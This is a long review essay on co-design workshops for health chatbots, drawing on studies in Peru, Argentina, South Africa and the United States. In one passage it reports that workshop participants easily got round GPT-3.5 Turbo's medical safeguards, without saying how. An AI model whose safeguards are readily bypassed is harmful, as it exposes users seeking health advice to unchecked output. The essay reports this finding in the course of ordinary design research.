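A picture can protect the identity of the person telling a story, but taboo words are still impolite to say. The women in Sweetwaters already had a drawing of someone else, and it did not help much. They might have found it a little easier to invent a story about her than to give examples from their own lives.

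Seniority also affected who spoke and who led. Two members of the local royal family and a headman representing the royal council came to the Limpopo workshop. A member of the royal family opened the meeting, the other participants let the royals answer questions first, and two senior members of the community led the design work. Till and colleagues had not known the leaders were coming. With notice, they would have asked the leaders beforehand to help the mothers take the lead. But rank also helped, because the headman spoke openly about care after childbirth, which made the subject easier to discuss.

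In Soweto and Cape Town, women talked freely about their bodies, religion and absent fathers. Till and colleagues cite research suggesting that *hlonipha* is weaker in cities. But no fathers attended either workshop, so we can't tell whether the women talked more freely because they lived in a city or because there were no men in the room.

One remedy is to hold separate workshops for men and women. Till and colleagues recommend this in some cases, especially for sensitive topics in rural areas, but warn that mothers and fathers would then not hear each other. Mothers might have missed, for example, the discussion in Limpopo of the card about involving fathers, which the men started. One, a community leader, said that fathers got bored at home and went to the tavern. Another father disagreed, saying that women would not let men share in raising their children.

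The same card shows how a vote can hide a problem. People in Limpopo kept looking for fathers on the other cards and asking where they were, yet the fathers card received the fewest votes there. It also got few votes in Sweetwaters, where the researchers thought that women saw raising children as their own job. Perhaps some people also doubted that a design workshop could do anything about the tavern. Absent fathers stayed in the results only because the team kept recordings and notes as well as the rankings. In Soweto, the women included help from fathers in their designs for parents' wellbeing.

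### Getting there, and staying

Some obstacles have nothing to do with the method. Ortega and colleagues worked in Manchay, on the edge of Lima, and in the highland city of Huánuco. They ran into many difficulties even though they had expected them.

In Huánuco, the researchers could not find a large room to rent near the health centre, so they used the centre's auditorium. This was convenient for staff, who came during working hours, but most arrived late because they were fitting the workshop around their jobs. The first session started 40 minutes late, partly because some of the centre's health promoters were at a training session called at the last minute. By the time the group had finished criticising the existing ideas, it was getting dark and people wanted to go home. The researchers held the other half a month later.

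In Manchay, the health promoter who invited the carers told them to come an hour early, to be safe. Some of those who came early complained that the workshop started late.

The researchers paid for travel and set up a play area with a mat and toys in the same room, where team members and health promoters looked after the children. One mother said this let her concentrate. But a few times a baby needed its mother, who had to feed it at the table or go elsewhere and could not fully concentrate. The crying may have distracted other people too. Some carers also had older children to get to school.

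These problems affected who was heard over time. The health workers attended the whole series, but many carers could not, and new carers took their places. By the later workshops, the health workers must have known the project far better than most carers, which gave them another advantage in discussion besides their training.

Carers also doubted their abilities, and some were nervous about drawing or speaking to the group. Health workers could dominate, but they could also help. One offered to draw if the carer supplied the idea. At another table, everyone encouraged a reluctant woman to present her work and applauded when she did.

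Illness also makes it harder to take part. Weiler, Farshchian and colleagues (2024), in *Practices of Participation and Co-Creation in Healthcare*, cite research in which older people with illnesses often felt tired, uncomfortable or bored while taking part, depending on the time of day. A five-hour workshop would be too much for many of them. The neighbourhood clinic from the earlier examples might learn more by visiting such a patient at home for half an hour with the drawings.

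### From recordings to themes

Workshops leave researchers with hours of overlapping talk to interpret. Peters and colleagues recorded the sessions on several phones and tablets, and Espinoza then transcribed the parts in which groups presented their stories to the whole room. This kept the work manageable, but the transcripts left out what groups said while making up their stories, including the versions they rejected. If a shy participant's idea was rejected at her table, it did not reach the findings.

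Dorian Peters, who led the analysis, translated the transcripts into English and kept the Spanish alongside. This was wise, because a literal translation can be seriously misleading. An Ecuadorian participant in Cardiff said that pharmacies had been *vacunadas*, literally "vaccinated", and explained that here the word meant extorted by criminals.

Peters next coded the transcripts. A code is a short label, such as "cost of transport", that a researcher attaches to a passage to help find and compare similar passages. The first set had 62 codes, applied to 682 excerpts. Two colleagues who had helped run the workshops suggested additions, including codes about education. Peters also split some broad codes into narrower ones, such as a theme about the importance of family and social life that contained several different ideas. The team arranged the final 107 codes as 55 themes and 52 sub-themes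 in six categories. Five categories were about health conversations and access to care, and one was about chatbots.

The method, reflexive thematic analysis, treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the work, so the usual check of having two people code the same text and measuring how often they agree would not be appropriate. Readers instead have to judge whether the quotations support the themes. Another team could reasonably have produced a different set of themes from the same transcripts, and the number 107 doesn't measure how much people said.

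Under one of the smaller themes, a participant in Lima remarked that in some places people receive and process information as a community. The researchers thought this significant because it suggested a more collective approach to health, and in their discussion they describe the community as, at least sometimes, a "collective decision-making unit". They may be right, since they found a similar pattern in an account of health workers in India. But their interpretation goes beyond the remark, because the participant didn't mention making decisions together.

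One worksheet from Huancayo illustrates these choices. A group of lay people turned a drawing (the article doesn't say which) into a story about a man called José. The group said that José had not taken responsibility for his health, perhaps because nobody had taught him as a child that you can see a doctor even when you aren't in pain. He also didn't know how a health centre worked, or that he would have to queue, make an appointment and bring certain documents.

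Espinoza transcribed the group's account and Peters translated it. The passage became an example of the sub-theme "delay or reluctance to access formal care", which belongs to a category on constraints to health care, alongside cost, distance and shortages of medicine.

Other labels would fit the passage as well. A researcher interested in education might have stressed what José never learned, and a designer who reads the passage that way will probably want a chatbot that explains how to make an appointment. Someone who coded it as "complicated admission procedures" might instead ask the health centre why José needs so many documents.

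## How is the chatbot brought into the workshop?

In the Latin American workshops, participants worked in groups to make up stories in the morning. Over lunch, the researchers wrote a Spanish persona prompt of 200 to 300 words for each group, so that participants could spend time afterwards talking to a chatbot that played a character from their story. Other facilitators have asked people to play the chatbot, to question ChatGPT or to wish for a magical tool. The choice of method affects what participants know about chatbots when they start giving opinions, and which opinions the exercise lets them express.

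### From a story to a character

Peters and colleagues give the example of a story about a young couple seeking prenatal care. The prompt for such a group described one member of the couple, including their background, motivation and need for information. Suppose the researchers chose the woman, whom the group had called Lucía. The prompt might describe her as 19 and four months pregnant, living with her boyfriend's parents, who think clinics are for sick people, and wanting to know which tests she needs. A participant could then ask why she hadn't seen a midwife, and the model would generate an answer to fit the description.

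An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the start of a long conversation may no longer be included. The researchers therefore put the description in the chatbot's standing instructions, which accompany every message.

Even so, 300 words leave out most of a life. If someone asks whether Lucía's mother was ever ill, the model has to make up an answer, which depends partly on a setting called temperature. Suppose after the words "My mother had", the model gives "diabetes" a probability of 60%, "asthma" 30% and "malaria" 10%. At a temperature of 1, it picks among them with those odds. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to about 47%, 33% and 19%, so the unusual answer becomes more likely. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which raises diabetes to about 78%.

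Peters and colleagues adjusted the model's temperature to encourage creativity. They note that a high setting can help when a character needs a family history, but the model may then contradict itself or produce symptoms that don't fit together. A group might mistake a contradiction for a sign that the patient is hiding something, as real patients also do.

The researchers, not the participants, wrote the prompt. Over one lunch, they decided which member of the couple would speak and which parts of the story to keep. If they chose Lucía, her boyfriend appeared only in what she said about him. Reading the prompt aloud and letting the group correct it would have been an easy safeguard.

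### What an invented patient can show

The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, so its mistakes are little guide to how current chatbots behave. Participants in Argentina noticed that it could handle local slang, such as *chongueo*, meaning casual sex. They also noticed that they could easily get round its medical safeguards, and that every reply ended with a suggestion to consult a doctor. A patient wouldn't normally talk that way, so the participants were apparently talking partly to their character and partly to a general chatbot.

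This confusion matters because the researchers wanted to learn about chatbots that advise patients, but Lucía would be the one needing advice. Talking to her can show whether the software understands local speech and how readily it makes things up, and may remind a doctor how hard it is to get information from someone who is frightened. Talking to her can't show whether a chatbot would give Lucía good advice, or whether she would follow it if her boyfriend's parents disagreed.

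People who test health chatbots use simulated patients differently. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) describes a test in which one LLM plays the patient and another is the health assistant being tested. The patient's instructions are to raise the most pressing concern first and not to recite the background, so the assistant has to ask for it. A workshop could borrow this arrangement by having the group's character consult an advising chatbot while the participants watch and object. They would then be judging the kind of product a clinic might buy.

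Simulated people can also be too convincing. *She was useful, but a bit too optimistic* (2025), a paper on designers talking to simulated users, warns that a model may invent feelings and circumstances that seem authentic. Workshop participants are well placed to object because they know more about such lives than most designers do, but they may be more forgiving of a character they helped to create.

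Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, found some evidence of this in a study of home energy. Twelve people in the UK helped build AI agents to represent them. An LLM drafted a description of each person from survey answers, and the person then corrected it and tried out the agent in an interview. Most came to think their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when people and agents separately answered questions about the same five scenarios, the match was mixed. The agents' answers were more similar to each other, more decisive and more abstract than the people's.

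Fell argues that taking part can work as an "overtrust engine". The study was small, and choosing an electricity tariff is very different from prenatal care. But its participants could compare the agent with themselves, whereas nobody can survey Lucía to check whether the chatbot represented her accurately.

### Asking what would follow

After talking to the characters, participants discussed the risks and opportunities of chatbots in their own health systems. The workshops included consequence scanning, a structured group discussion of a product's intended and unintended consequences. Doteveryone, a British think tank, developed the method for teams that make digital products. A team lists both kinds of consequences, then decides which good ones to focus on and which bad ones to reduce.

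For a prenatal chatbot, an intended consequence might be that Lucía can ask about a pain at night, when the clinic is closed. Unintended consequences might be that her boyfriend's mother reads the conversation on a shared phone, or that a manager sees fewer women calling and cuts the midwife's hours. A designer could let Lucía hide her messages, but only the manager can protect the midwife's hours.

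This discussion covers things that people would miss when talking with Lucía, because people chatting with a character mostly notice its replies. But it still starts from a product, so a facilitator could also ask what would happen if the clinic built nothing.

### Playing the chatbot

People can also explore a chatbot without any software. Wiratunga, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *FitChat*, worked with eight people over 60 on a voice chatbot to encourage exercise. They held three workshops a month apart, and each person came to at least one. In the first workshop, the researchers introduced the idea of a voice chatbot and asked for views on features they had in mind, such as setting goals. Later, participants worked in pairs to act out tasks that the workshops had already identified, with one person playing the chatbot and the other playing the user.

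Whoever plays the chatbot soon discovers what users leave out. If a man says he'll play golf this week, the person playing the chatbot has to ask which day. The finished software similarly had blanks for the activity, the day and the number of steps, and it asked questions until it had what it needed. Participants also complained that fitness apps didn't recognise activities such as golf and dancing, so the chatbot let people set goals for activities as well as steps.

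But a person playing the chatbot may understand things that a real chatbot would miss. In later tests of the app, people often said that they wanted to set "a steps goal" or "an activity goal", although the instructions told them to say only that they wanted to set a goal. Neither a role-play partner nor a current LLM would have needed the exact phrase, but a human partner might also hear from someone's voice that "I had no time" is an excuse, and tease him about it.

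Role play costs almost nothing and requires no reading or typing, so it would suit many people who struggle with worksheets. It is best for working out the details of a conversation the group has already decided it wants. The pairs in Wiratunga and colleagues' workshops could show how a chatbot should ask about golf, but not whether they would have preferred a walking group.

### Trying ChatGPT first

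*From Efficiency to Meaning* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes seven online workshops held in the summer of 2025 with 23 adolescents aged 14 to 17. Each participant imagined that their mother had just learned she had coeliac disease, in which eating gluten damages the intestine. They wrote down their first questions, such as "What will we eat?", and then asked ChatGPT. Each group then listed problems the mother might face, chose one and designed an AI solution for the year 2035. Finally, participants imagined having the symptoms themselves.

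This was a more direct test than talking to Lucía, because ChatGPT was giving health information to a worried relative. The adolescents liked its summaries, bold keywords and plain language, and many said they felt informed, but they were less able to tell whether the answers were right. The researchers and the doctors advising them had chosen coeliac disease because teenagers were unlikely to know much about it, and people who had lived with it for years would have been harder to impress.

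Trying a product first also gives people an example to copy, a risk that experiments on design fixation have demonstrated. But the resulting designs did not look much like ChatGPT. Four groups designed phone apps, and the others designed a robot, a robot paired with a smartwatch, and a portable food scanner. Drawing online had been difficult in the first workshop, so Lee and colleagues gave the later groups pictures of devices, including a phone, a smartwatch and a robot. Most designs used one of these. The first group had no pictures and also designed an app, so the pictures can't fully explain the designs.

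The tasks all assumed that AI would help, even with telling a trusted adult about one's symptoms. A few participants disagreed, including one girl who said that she could just tell her mother and that "there is no need for AI". The storyboard had no space for this answer, but the group discussions did. Her mother's view would have been useful too, since the design task was about mothers and none took part.

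### Magic, and permission to refuse

In *Co-designing for the Triad*, Chung, Snyder and colleagues (2026) asked participants to invent a tool without specifying what kind. They studied how families and staff make decisions about a child's chronic kidney disease. Six patients aged 13 to 17, six family caregivers and seven health workers met online in separate groups. The researchers first explained how technology might help people decide together. Participants then looked at a storyboard of a family at a first clinic visit, away from the clinic and at a follow-up, and marked what got in each character's way. Finally, they invented a "magical tool" to remove some of these obstacles.

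When people are asked to imagine a magical tool, they don't have to guess what software can do. One caregiver imagined a simulation in which children could practise talking to the doctor. Another wanted patients to be able to ask questions anonymously, because patients sometimes think their questions are "dumb". A developer could build either one today.

Asking people to imagine a magical tool also hides what it would cost, and it still assumes that the answer is a tool. One prompt even asked what information the tool should display. But one patient wanted more one-on-one time with the medical team, without feeling that someone else was watching, which a clinic could provide by asking a parent to wait outside. Chung and colleagues could easily have missed this if they had kept only the drawings of tools.

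In *We Are the Dirty Hands*, Green, Ruth and colleagues (2026) explicitly encouraged participants to criticise or reject the technology, and deliberately left flaws in the prototype. They held the workshops in late 2024 with 24 professional caregivers (18 home aides and six nursing assistants). The technology was an imaginary system of cameras and other sensors in an older person's home, with a voice assistant for the client and an app for the caregiver. For practice, participants redesigned an intelligent toilet, first with magic, then with technology from 100 years ago, and then in a way that would get them fired.

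Some caregivers rejected the system. One aide asked whether it would take away her job, then said "Disable the machine" and "Kick the robot". The researchers paid participants $35 an hour, and this evidently didn't stop everyone from criticizing the system. But these women had their livelihoods to protect and might have objected without being invited to. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the invitation helped.

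The later activities left less room for refusal than the practice round, in which one aide's magical improvement to the toilet was to have the Hulk destroy it. Participants now had to propose three changes to the system, involving a device, a wearable and a screen. In the last round, they could not introduce new laws, and any response to a harm had to include a physical or digital object. An aide who feared losing hours could design a switch for the camera, but not a contract that guaranteed her hours.

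Green and colleagues conclude that caregivers should influence where such a system's role ends, but their five guidelines are all about how to design one. Permission to refuse a chatbot would mean more if participants knew what would happen afterwards. For example, a clinic could tell them whether it would spend the chatbot money on a receptionist instead.

### When AI draws the design

Participants can now use generative AI to turn their ideas into working screens during the workshop, a job designers usually do afterwards. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people, mostly students and other young adults, to redesign the Apple or Google health app. In online sessions of about an hour, participants put their ideas on sticky notes, then described them to Figma Make, a tool that generates clickable screens from written requests. On average,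 they rated their sense of control at 4.3 out of 5.

Still, the finished designs were not entirely theirs. Nobody can specify every detail of a screen, so the tool fills the gaps, often with familiar patterns. The person then changes what bothers her and leaves the rest. Some of what remains is what she asked for, some is a suggestion she liked, and some she may barely have noticed. Bhat and colleagues call this an attribution problem, because a researcher looking at the screen can't tell which is which.

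One woman disliked the tool's first way of showing her menstrual cycle but accepted a display of the cycle's phases, which she "wouldn't have actually thought of". Another wanted her activity goals to adjust when she was ill or on holiday. The tool added a multiplier for the goal, but she would have preferred it to ask her how the goal should change.

The chatbots were especially alike. Three participants asked for one, and all three got message bubbles, suggested questions and a box to type in. In at least one case, this layout came from the tool. The participant had supplied a picture and asked for the app's bottom menu to turn into the text box, but the tool kept its standard layout and changed only a label. For the other two, the layout may reflect what people now expect of a chatbot.

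Some of what participants wanted never appeared in the designs. Each new version took two to ten minutes, so people saved up their requests or dropped them. One man talked about badges, explanations of his data and a workout plan that adapted to him, but asked only for a workout tracker. Participants ranked privacy third among six values, yet nobody requested a privacy feature, perhaps because privacy is hard to see on a screen. A clinic that studied only these designs might conclude that its patients didn't care about privacy.

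A further problem for groups is that a generated picture can change whose idea they discuss. Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*. At a Japanese science museum, 31 people in eight groups imagined future cities with digital signs. Facilitators turned each discussion into a prompt, showed the group the resulting image and repeated the process two to four times.

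In one group, several people wanted signs that would help in a disaster. The prompt mentioned missing people and relief supplies, but the image mainly showed roads. The group then discussed lanes and traffic, although nobody had decided to drop the disaster signs, and the person who had suggested putting signs into the road surface became central to the conversation. Another participant asked whether the park they had discussed was somewhere else, and did not speak again on the recording.

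Pictures also helped people reject their own ideas. Members of another group had proposed putting displays on bridges, guardrails and road surfaces. When they saw them all in one scene, they found it artificial and tiring, and one said, "I would not want to go to a place like this". Reading a generated conversation in which their chatbot breaks bad news might help patients judge their ideas in the same way. However, Kubota and colleagues had no groups working without images, and discussions change direction without them too, so the pictures may not have caused the change of mind.

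Both teams suggest remedies but have not tested them yet. Bhat and colleagues would have the tool produce several responses to the first request, so that participants can say what each gets right or wrong before refining any of them. They would also keep every prompt and output. Kubota and colleagues would pause between images to ask who would use and maintain the technology, which concerns are missing from the image, and which ideas to carry forward.

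For chatbots, the records are probably more useful than the extra versions, since a tool that gave three people the same layout may well repeat it when one person asks for three versions. The records are also easy to keep. If a patient's design includes a button for booking appointments, the clinic can use them to check whether she asked for it.

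## What do people say about their health conversations?

Most of what the Latin American participants said about health was unrelated to chatbots. They described patients who hide things from their doctors, grandparents who see no need for clinics, and criminals who pose as health workers. Peters and colleagues sorted these comments into five categories: what helps or blocks a health conversation, what the patient brings to it, who else takes part, how family and culture affect it, and what keeps people from getting care at all. They call some themes major and others minor, but don't report how many groups raised each one.

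### What patients hold back

Participants agreed that people mostly talk about health because they, or someone they know, already have a problem. How well these conversations go depends heavily on trust. Professionals said that patients are sometimes dishonest because they feel embarrassed, fear a diagnosis or don't want their relatives to find out. One professional in Córdoba believed that patients are more truthful with computers.

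Lay people described the same silence from the patient's side. A group in Lima told a story about a man called Jesús, who expected health staff to marginalise him because he had no money. A doctor might find him evasive when he is only trying to avoid humiliation. He might well tell a chatbot more, since it can't see how he is dressed, but he would still have to face health staff afterwards.

Across the workshops, participants also wanted health workers to be kind and to listen. In a story from professionals in Lima, a doctor wonders whether an overwhelmed patient has understood her diagnosis. The doctor asks what she is afraid of, rather than repeating the diagnosis. A professional in Córdoba explained that very anxious people can't take in much of what they hear.

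Patients also differ in how much they want to know. Some want every detail, while others tell the doctor, "just tell me what to do". The professional who described them called judging how much to say an art, and thought the right amount depended on a patient's education and expectations. A chatbot could ask people which kind of answer they prefer, but it would need to ask more than once, because a woman who wants every figure from a routine blood test may want only the next step after a cancer diagnosis.

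### Who else takes part

Patients have often heard from several other people before they see a doctor. A professional in Lima mentioned the grandmother who knows about medicinal herbs, and the custom of passing an egg over someone who "has a fright", a folk illness that people in much of Latin America recognise. Another mentioned priests, because pain or serious illness often brings people closer to God.

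A professional in Córdoba complained that newspapers spread poorly interpreted research, which makes people start to lose trust in medicine. Doctors there used to dislike it when patients looked up their conditions online, but the medical faculty now tries to guide people to accredited websites so that doctor and patient can decide together.

Insurers and employers are less obvious participants in health conversations. In a story from Carlos Paz, an insurer refuses to pay for a woman's treatment, and she has to seek help from public organisations or charities. The insurer determines which treatments are worth discussing, even though it never speaks to her doctor. Employers can require health checks, and colleagues pass on health information at work. A lay group in Huancayo added that employers might refuse to hire someone with a stigmatised disease, which would leave that person poorer and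 more dependent on family.

### When the family decides

One woman in Lima said that clinics won't see older people who come alone, and that staff often begin by asking, "Why have you come by yourself? Don't you have children?" This is one person's account, and nobody checked how many clinics do this. But a chatbot that sends an older woman to such a clinic without telling her to bring someone gives correct medical advice that she can't follow, because the clinic will turn her away. If her children have emigrated, changing the chatbot's wording won't help, and the clinic needs to change its practice.

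Lay people in Huancayo described how relatives affect younger women's care. Many women move into their in-laws' house when they marry. The older generation had their babies at home and may believe that women don't need a health centre to give birth. Husbands or in-laws sometimes stop women from going, especially if the staff are men. The same workshop produced a story about a young woman with HIV who faces prejudice even from a "modern" family and fears she won't fulfil herself as a woman because she might pass the virus to a baby.

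Peters and colleagues conclude that patients and their families often make decisions as one unit. This probably affects design more than anything else in the study, because designers usually build a chatbot for one user, with one account and one history. In the stories from Huancayo, the relationships that mattered were with people who weren't in the conversation. Researchers who study culture in language models, by contrast, mostly consider the relationship between the two speakers. For example, a Japanese chatbot needs to know a person's age to address her politely.

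Suppose a pregnant woman there asks a chatbot whether to give birth at the health centre. The chatbot lists the benefits and urges her to register. She already agrees, but her mother-in-law doesn't. A short voice message to play at dinner, or the name of a female midwife, might help her more.

Peters and colleagues cite a news report of a real case like this in India. A health worker photographed newspaper articles in which doctors corrected common health myths, and shared the photos by phone. After ten such messages, one family allowed a pregnant woman to follow the health worker's advice, and her haemoglobin rose within 12 days. This is a single anecdote, but the health worker had correctly identified the family as the people she needed to persuade.

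Designing for the family also carries a serious risk, because the relatives who could support a patient may be the ones she is hiding from, as in the HIV story. Professionals also said that patients are less honest when family members are in the room. A chatbot that included the mother-in-law by default would give more power to someone who already has a lot of it. Families often decide together, but that doesn't mean they should. It seems safer to keep conversations private unless the patient chooses to share something, although even that may not protect her on a shared phone.

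Two of the researchers, Calvo and Peters, later developed the idea in *Convivial Conversational Agents* (2025). They argue that designers should judge a chatbot partly by its effect on relationships, since it could help its user while her carers gradually withdraw. They admit that the psychological questionnaires they would use rely on self-reports, and so can't show how a family is doing as a group. One of their examples is a set of mindfulness exercises on a voice assistant for people with early dementia to use together with their carers. A team that included Calvo designed the exercises with both groups. The example is encouraging, but it is much easier to design for two people who want to meditate together than for a family that disagrees about where a baby should be born.

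### Obstacles that better conversation won't remove

Lack of money was the main obstacle in people's stories. People struggled to pay for medicine and treatment, and some also couldn't afford the fare to the clinic or time off work.

Fear of crime was another obstacle. In a story from professionals in Lima, neighbours notice health workers visiting at odd times, and someone warns the neighbourhood WhatsApp group about criminals posing as health workers. Since real community health workers in Peru also go door to door, a resident who refuses to open the door may be sensibly cautious rather than ignorant. A clinic whose chatbot messages people from an unfamiliar number should expect the same reaction.

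### What South African parents put first

The picture-card workshops in South Africa also began with health. Participants ranked the ten cards, as Coleman, Till and colleagues (2023) report in *Reconsidering Priorities for Digital Maternal and Child Health*. Parents' emotional wellbeing came first in Soweto, Cape Town and Limpopo. Participants in Soweto and Limpopo put parenting skills second, while those in Cape Town chose accessible and affordable health information. In rural Sweetwaters, the top priorities were health information and misinformation about COVID-19, although Coleman and colleagues also list emotional support from health workers as a top priority there.

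Mothers in Soweto spoke bluntly about the people who were supposed to help them. One said a nurse had told her never to have another child. Another said that if you complain to your own mother, she calls you ungrateful and spoiled. In Cape Town, mothers of children with special needs found that the government's child health booklet did not apply to their babies. They got more comfort from each other. One remembered crying every day of the four months her baby spent in hospital, until another mother there talked to her. By the end of the workshop, the mothers had decided to set up a WhatsApp group.

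Emotion came up in Latin America too, but often as something that stops a patient from understanding information, whereas the South African mothers wanted help with the emotion itself. A designer who had read only the Latin American stories might make a chatbot explain a diagnosis more gently, which would do little for a mother who already understands the information but is exhausted.

The ranking can't show that South African parents worried less about money, because the researchers had chosen the ten card topics beforehand and none was about poverty or shortages of medicine in general. People brought up money anyway. A mother in Cape Town, looking at the card on access to information, said the woman in the picture couldn't afford medicine.

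Interviews from the same project confirm that the problem existed. For *Must you make an app?*, Klingberg, Motlhatlhedi and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 mothers, other caregivers and community health workers in Soweto. One caregiver said somebody had to be in the clinic queue by 5.30 a.m., or the visit would last until 4 p.m. Others had queued only to learn a vaccine or a deworming medicine hadn't arrived. Mothers also said staff gave them a booklet or an injection without explaining it.

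Traditional healers come up in both regions, and the South African parents explained why people go to them. Healers speak the same language as their patients and live in the neighbourhood, so nobody has to pay for a taxi. Some parents also thought the herbs sometimes helped. Many of these patients would go to a clinic if there were one nearby, but a health service might put their visits down to traditional belief and respond with a leaflet about modern medicine.

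### Older African Americans in the Midwest and beyond

*Engaging Low-Income African American Older Adults in Health Discussions* (2019) describes five design workshops about people's experiences of health and reports that participants' comfort with discussing their community's health differed from their comfort with discussing their own. This supports the use of invented characters in Latin America, which let people talk about illness without making it personal. It also fits the warning in *Deconstructing Community-based Collaborative Design* (Harrington, Erete and Piper, 2019) that collecting people's full personal stories can do unintended harm.

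A health chatbot usually starts by asking about the user's own symptoms. Some people might prefer to ask about their neighbourhood first, such as where others go for a blood pressure check, and mention their own reading later. Nobody in these workshops tested that, but it would be easy to try.

People in the 2019 workshops also talked about how much power they felt they had in a society that gives them unequal opportunities. Latin American participants similarly expected prejudice against poor people, foreigners and women of colour. These expectations have very different histories, and Black Americans have particular reasons to distrust medicine. But in both places, a designer who mistakes distrust for a lack of information will write more explanations for people who are reacting to how a clinic treated them.

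Language can add to this feeling of being an outsider. In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, 34 Black older adults from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit recorded their health questions in diaries and tried a Google Home voice assistant. The title refers to people changing how they speak to suit the listener, in this case a machine. Newer models probably understand more kinds of English, but someone who has spent years adjusting her speech for white doctors may do the same for a chatbot without being asked.

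Several findings recur across these projects. People in Peru and South Africa described unkind staff, long waits, missing medicines, and men or elders with a say over women's care. Participants in both Latin America and the United States expected prejudice. The projects are not fully independent, since the Latin American drawings came from the South African cards and a leader of the South African project helped recruit participants in Cardiff. Still, it seems unlikely that the drawings led people in both Soweto and Lima to invent medicine shortages.

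Other findings are much more local. Treating a fright with an egg is a Latin American practice, and the rules of *hlonipha* are southern African. Differences within a country can be just as large. Rural South African groups favoured community radio as a source of health information, while urban groups wanted videos and phone apps, so a chatbot designed for South Africa as a whole would be too general.

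### Three realms and an air filter

Peters and colleagues tried to fit their findings into a taxonomy of culture that computational linguists had developed for language models. Much of what people had talked about didn't fit. Dengue fever and a bad road through the jungle, for example, aren't culture, but they affect how people talk about health and what they do about it. The researchers therefore made a broader framework, which they call "pluriversal", a term from design theory for the ideal of a world with room for many different worlds.

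The framework has 18 themes in three realms. To show why they wanted all three, the researchers give the example of a chatbot that advises a woman with asthma to buy an electric air filter, when her house has no glass in the windows and the power often fails.

| Realm | What it includes | What a designer might ask about the air filter |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Medical history, emotions, knowledge, way of speaking | What sets off her asthma, and does she already have an inhaler? |
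| Relationships | Family, friends, colleagues, community, duties to others | Who decides what the household buys? Does someone smoke indoors? |
| Ecosystems | Health services, money, transport, crime, climate, traditions | Does the power stay on? Can the room be closed? |

An air filter works by repeatedly drawing a room's air through a fine mesh. In a house without window glass, air comes in from the street faster than the filter can clean it, and in a power cut the filter stops. The advice might be medically sound and in perfect Peruvian Spanish, but it would still be useless. The woman would probably conclude that the chatbot knows nothing about how she lives. She would see this as a cultural failure, although the causes are the building and the electricity supply.

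Five further themes apply to all the realms: tools and technologies, concepts, norms and morals, values and beliefs, and power and discrimination. Power might matter here if the landlord refuses to put in windows. The researchers added the theme of power and discrimination because the older taxonomy didn't cover it separately.

The framework is useful as a checklist. For example, a team that has thought hard about dialect and politeness may notice that it has overlooked transport, such as the bus. The framework is much less useful for deciding what to do first, because almost anything in a person's life fits somewhere in it and it does not rank its themes. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that there are countless ways to organise these ideas. They found the framework helpful in their own work, but did not test whether it leads other designers to make better chatbots.

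### Should a chatbot know more or ask more?

The usual remedy for such mistakes is more data, which is in short supply. Peters and colleagues cite an audit of AI training data in which creators at African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2% of the material. Much of the text about under-represented groups also comes from outsiders, so a model may learn how others describe them. Projects such as Latam-GPT, which aims to train a model on Latin American data, are meant to address these problems.

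But Peters and colleagues doubt that data alone can solve the problem. People live in a vast number of ways in Peru alone, and neighbours don't always think alike. Even detailed data about Huancayo would not show whether this particular woman's windows have glass. The researchers suggest that a chatbot might do better with humility and tolerance, which would mean assuming little, learning about people by talking with them, and not imposing values. They think designers could learn from psychotherapists and specialists in intercultural communication, who often talk with people whose lives are unfamiliar to them. They propose this as a direction for research and did not build such a chatbot.

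The best evidence that people would accept more questions comes from Google's *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to ask for missing details. In the experiment, 130 US adults discussed a health question of their own with both this chatbot and the ordinary model, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the chatbot that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, people had valued such questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

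The experiment supports only part of the proposal. Sayres and colleagues measured what people thought of the conversation, not whether the advice was right or whether anyone could follow it. The questioning chatbot also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, which may explain some of its higher ratings. They did not study culture. Someone with an itchy rash may be willing to say when it started, but less willing to tell a company's software that she can't afford window glass.

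Humility also depends on knowledge. A chatbot can't ask a good question about a fright, or understand the answer, if its model was trained on hardly any text about the illness. Peters and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT answered health questions less well in Chinese and Hindi than in English. That result is old, but a more modest tone won't close any gap that remains.

Tolerance also has limits. If a family won't let a woman with heavy bleeding go to hospital, a chatbot that treats every view with equal respect in practice sides with the family. Peters and colleagues accept that perfect neutrality is impossible, but they don't say where tolerance should stop. Clinicians would have to set that limit before anyone used the chatbot, and a workshop could then help them find wording that keeps the family listening.

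A clinic can usually combine the two approaches. It should not make patients explain things it could look up, such as which medicines the pharmacy has in stock or when the district expects power cuts. For everything else, the chatbot could follow its advice with a question such as "Would anything make that hard to do at home?" The woman with asthma could then mention her windows, even if no designer had thought of them.

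## Where do people want a chatbot in their health system, and where do they refuse it?

After a morning of stories about health, participants in the Latin American workshops discussed what a chatbot might do for people like their characters. They mostly wanted it to help before or after a consultation, such as by finding the right clinic or going over what the doctor had said. They wanted to leave the consultation itself to people. Other groups have chosen much the same roles for chatbots, but they disagree about whether a chatbot should assess or comfort patients, and whether patients should tell it their secrets.

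### Seven studies, most of them older than ChatGPT

Two studies are the best guide to what people want from current chatbots. *Young people's perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence* (Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops on Mia, a chatbot originally meant for professionals in Australian youth mental health services. The researchers wanted to adapt it for young people. For *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) worked with Asian, Black and Hispanic young adults in the US who already used chatbots every week.

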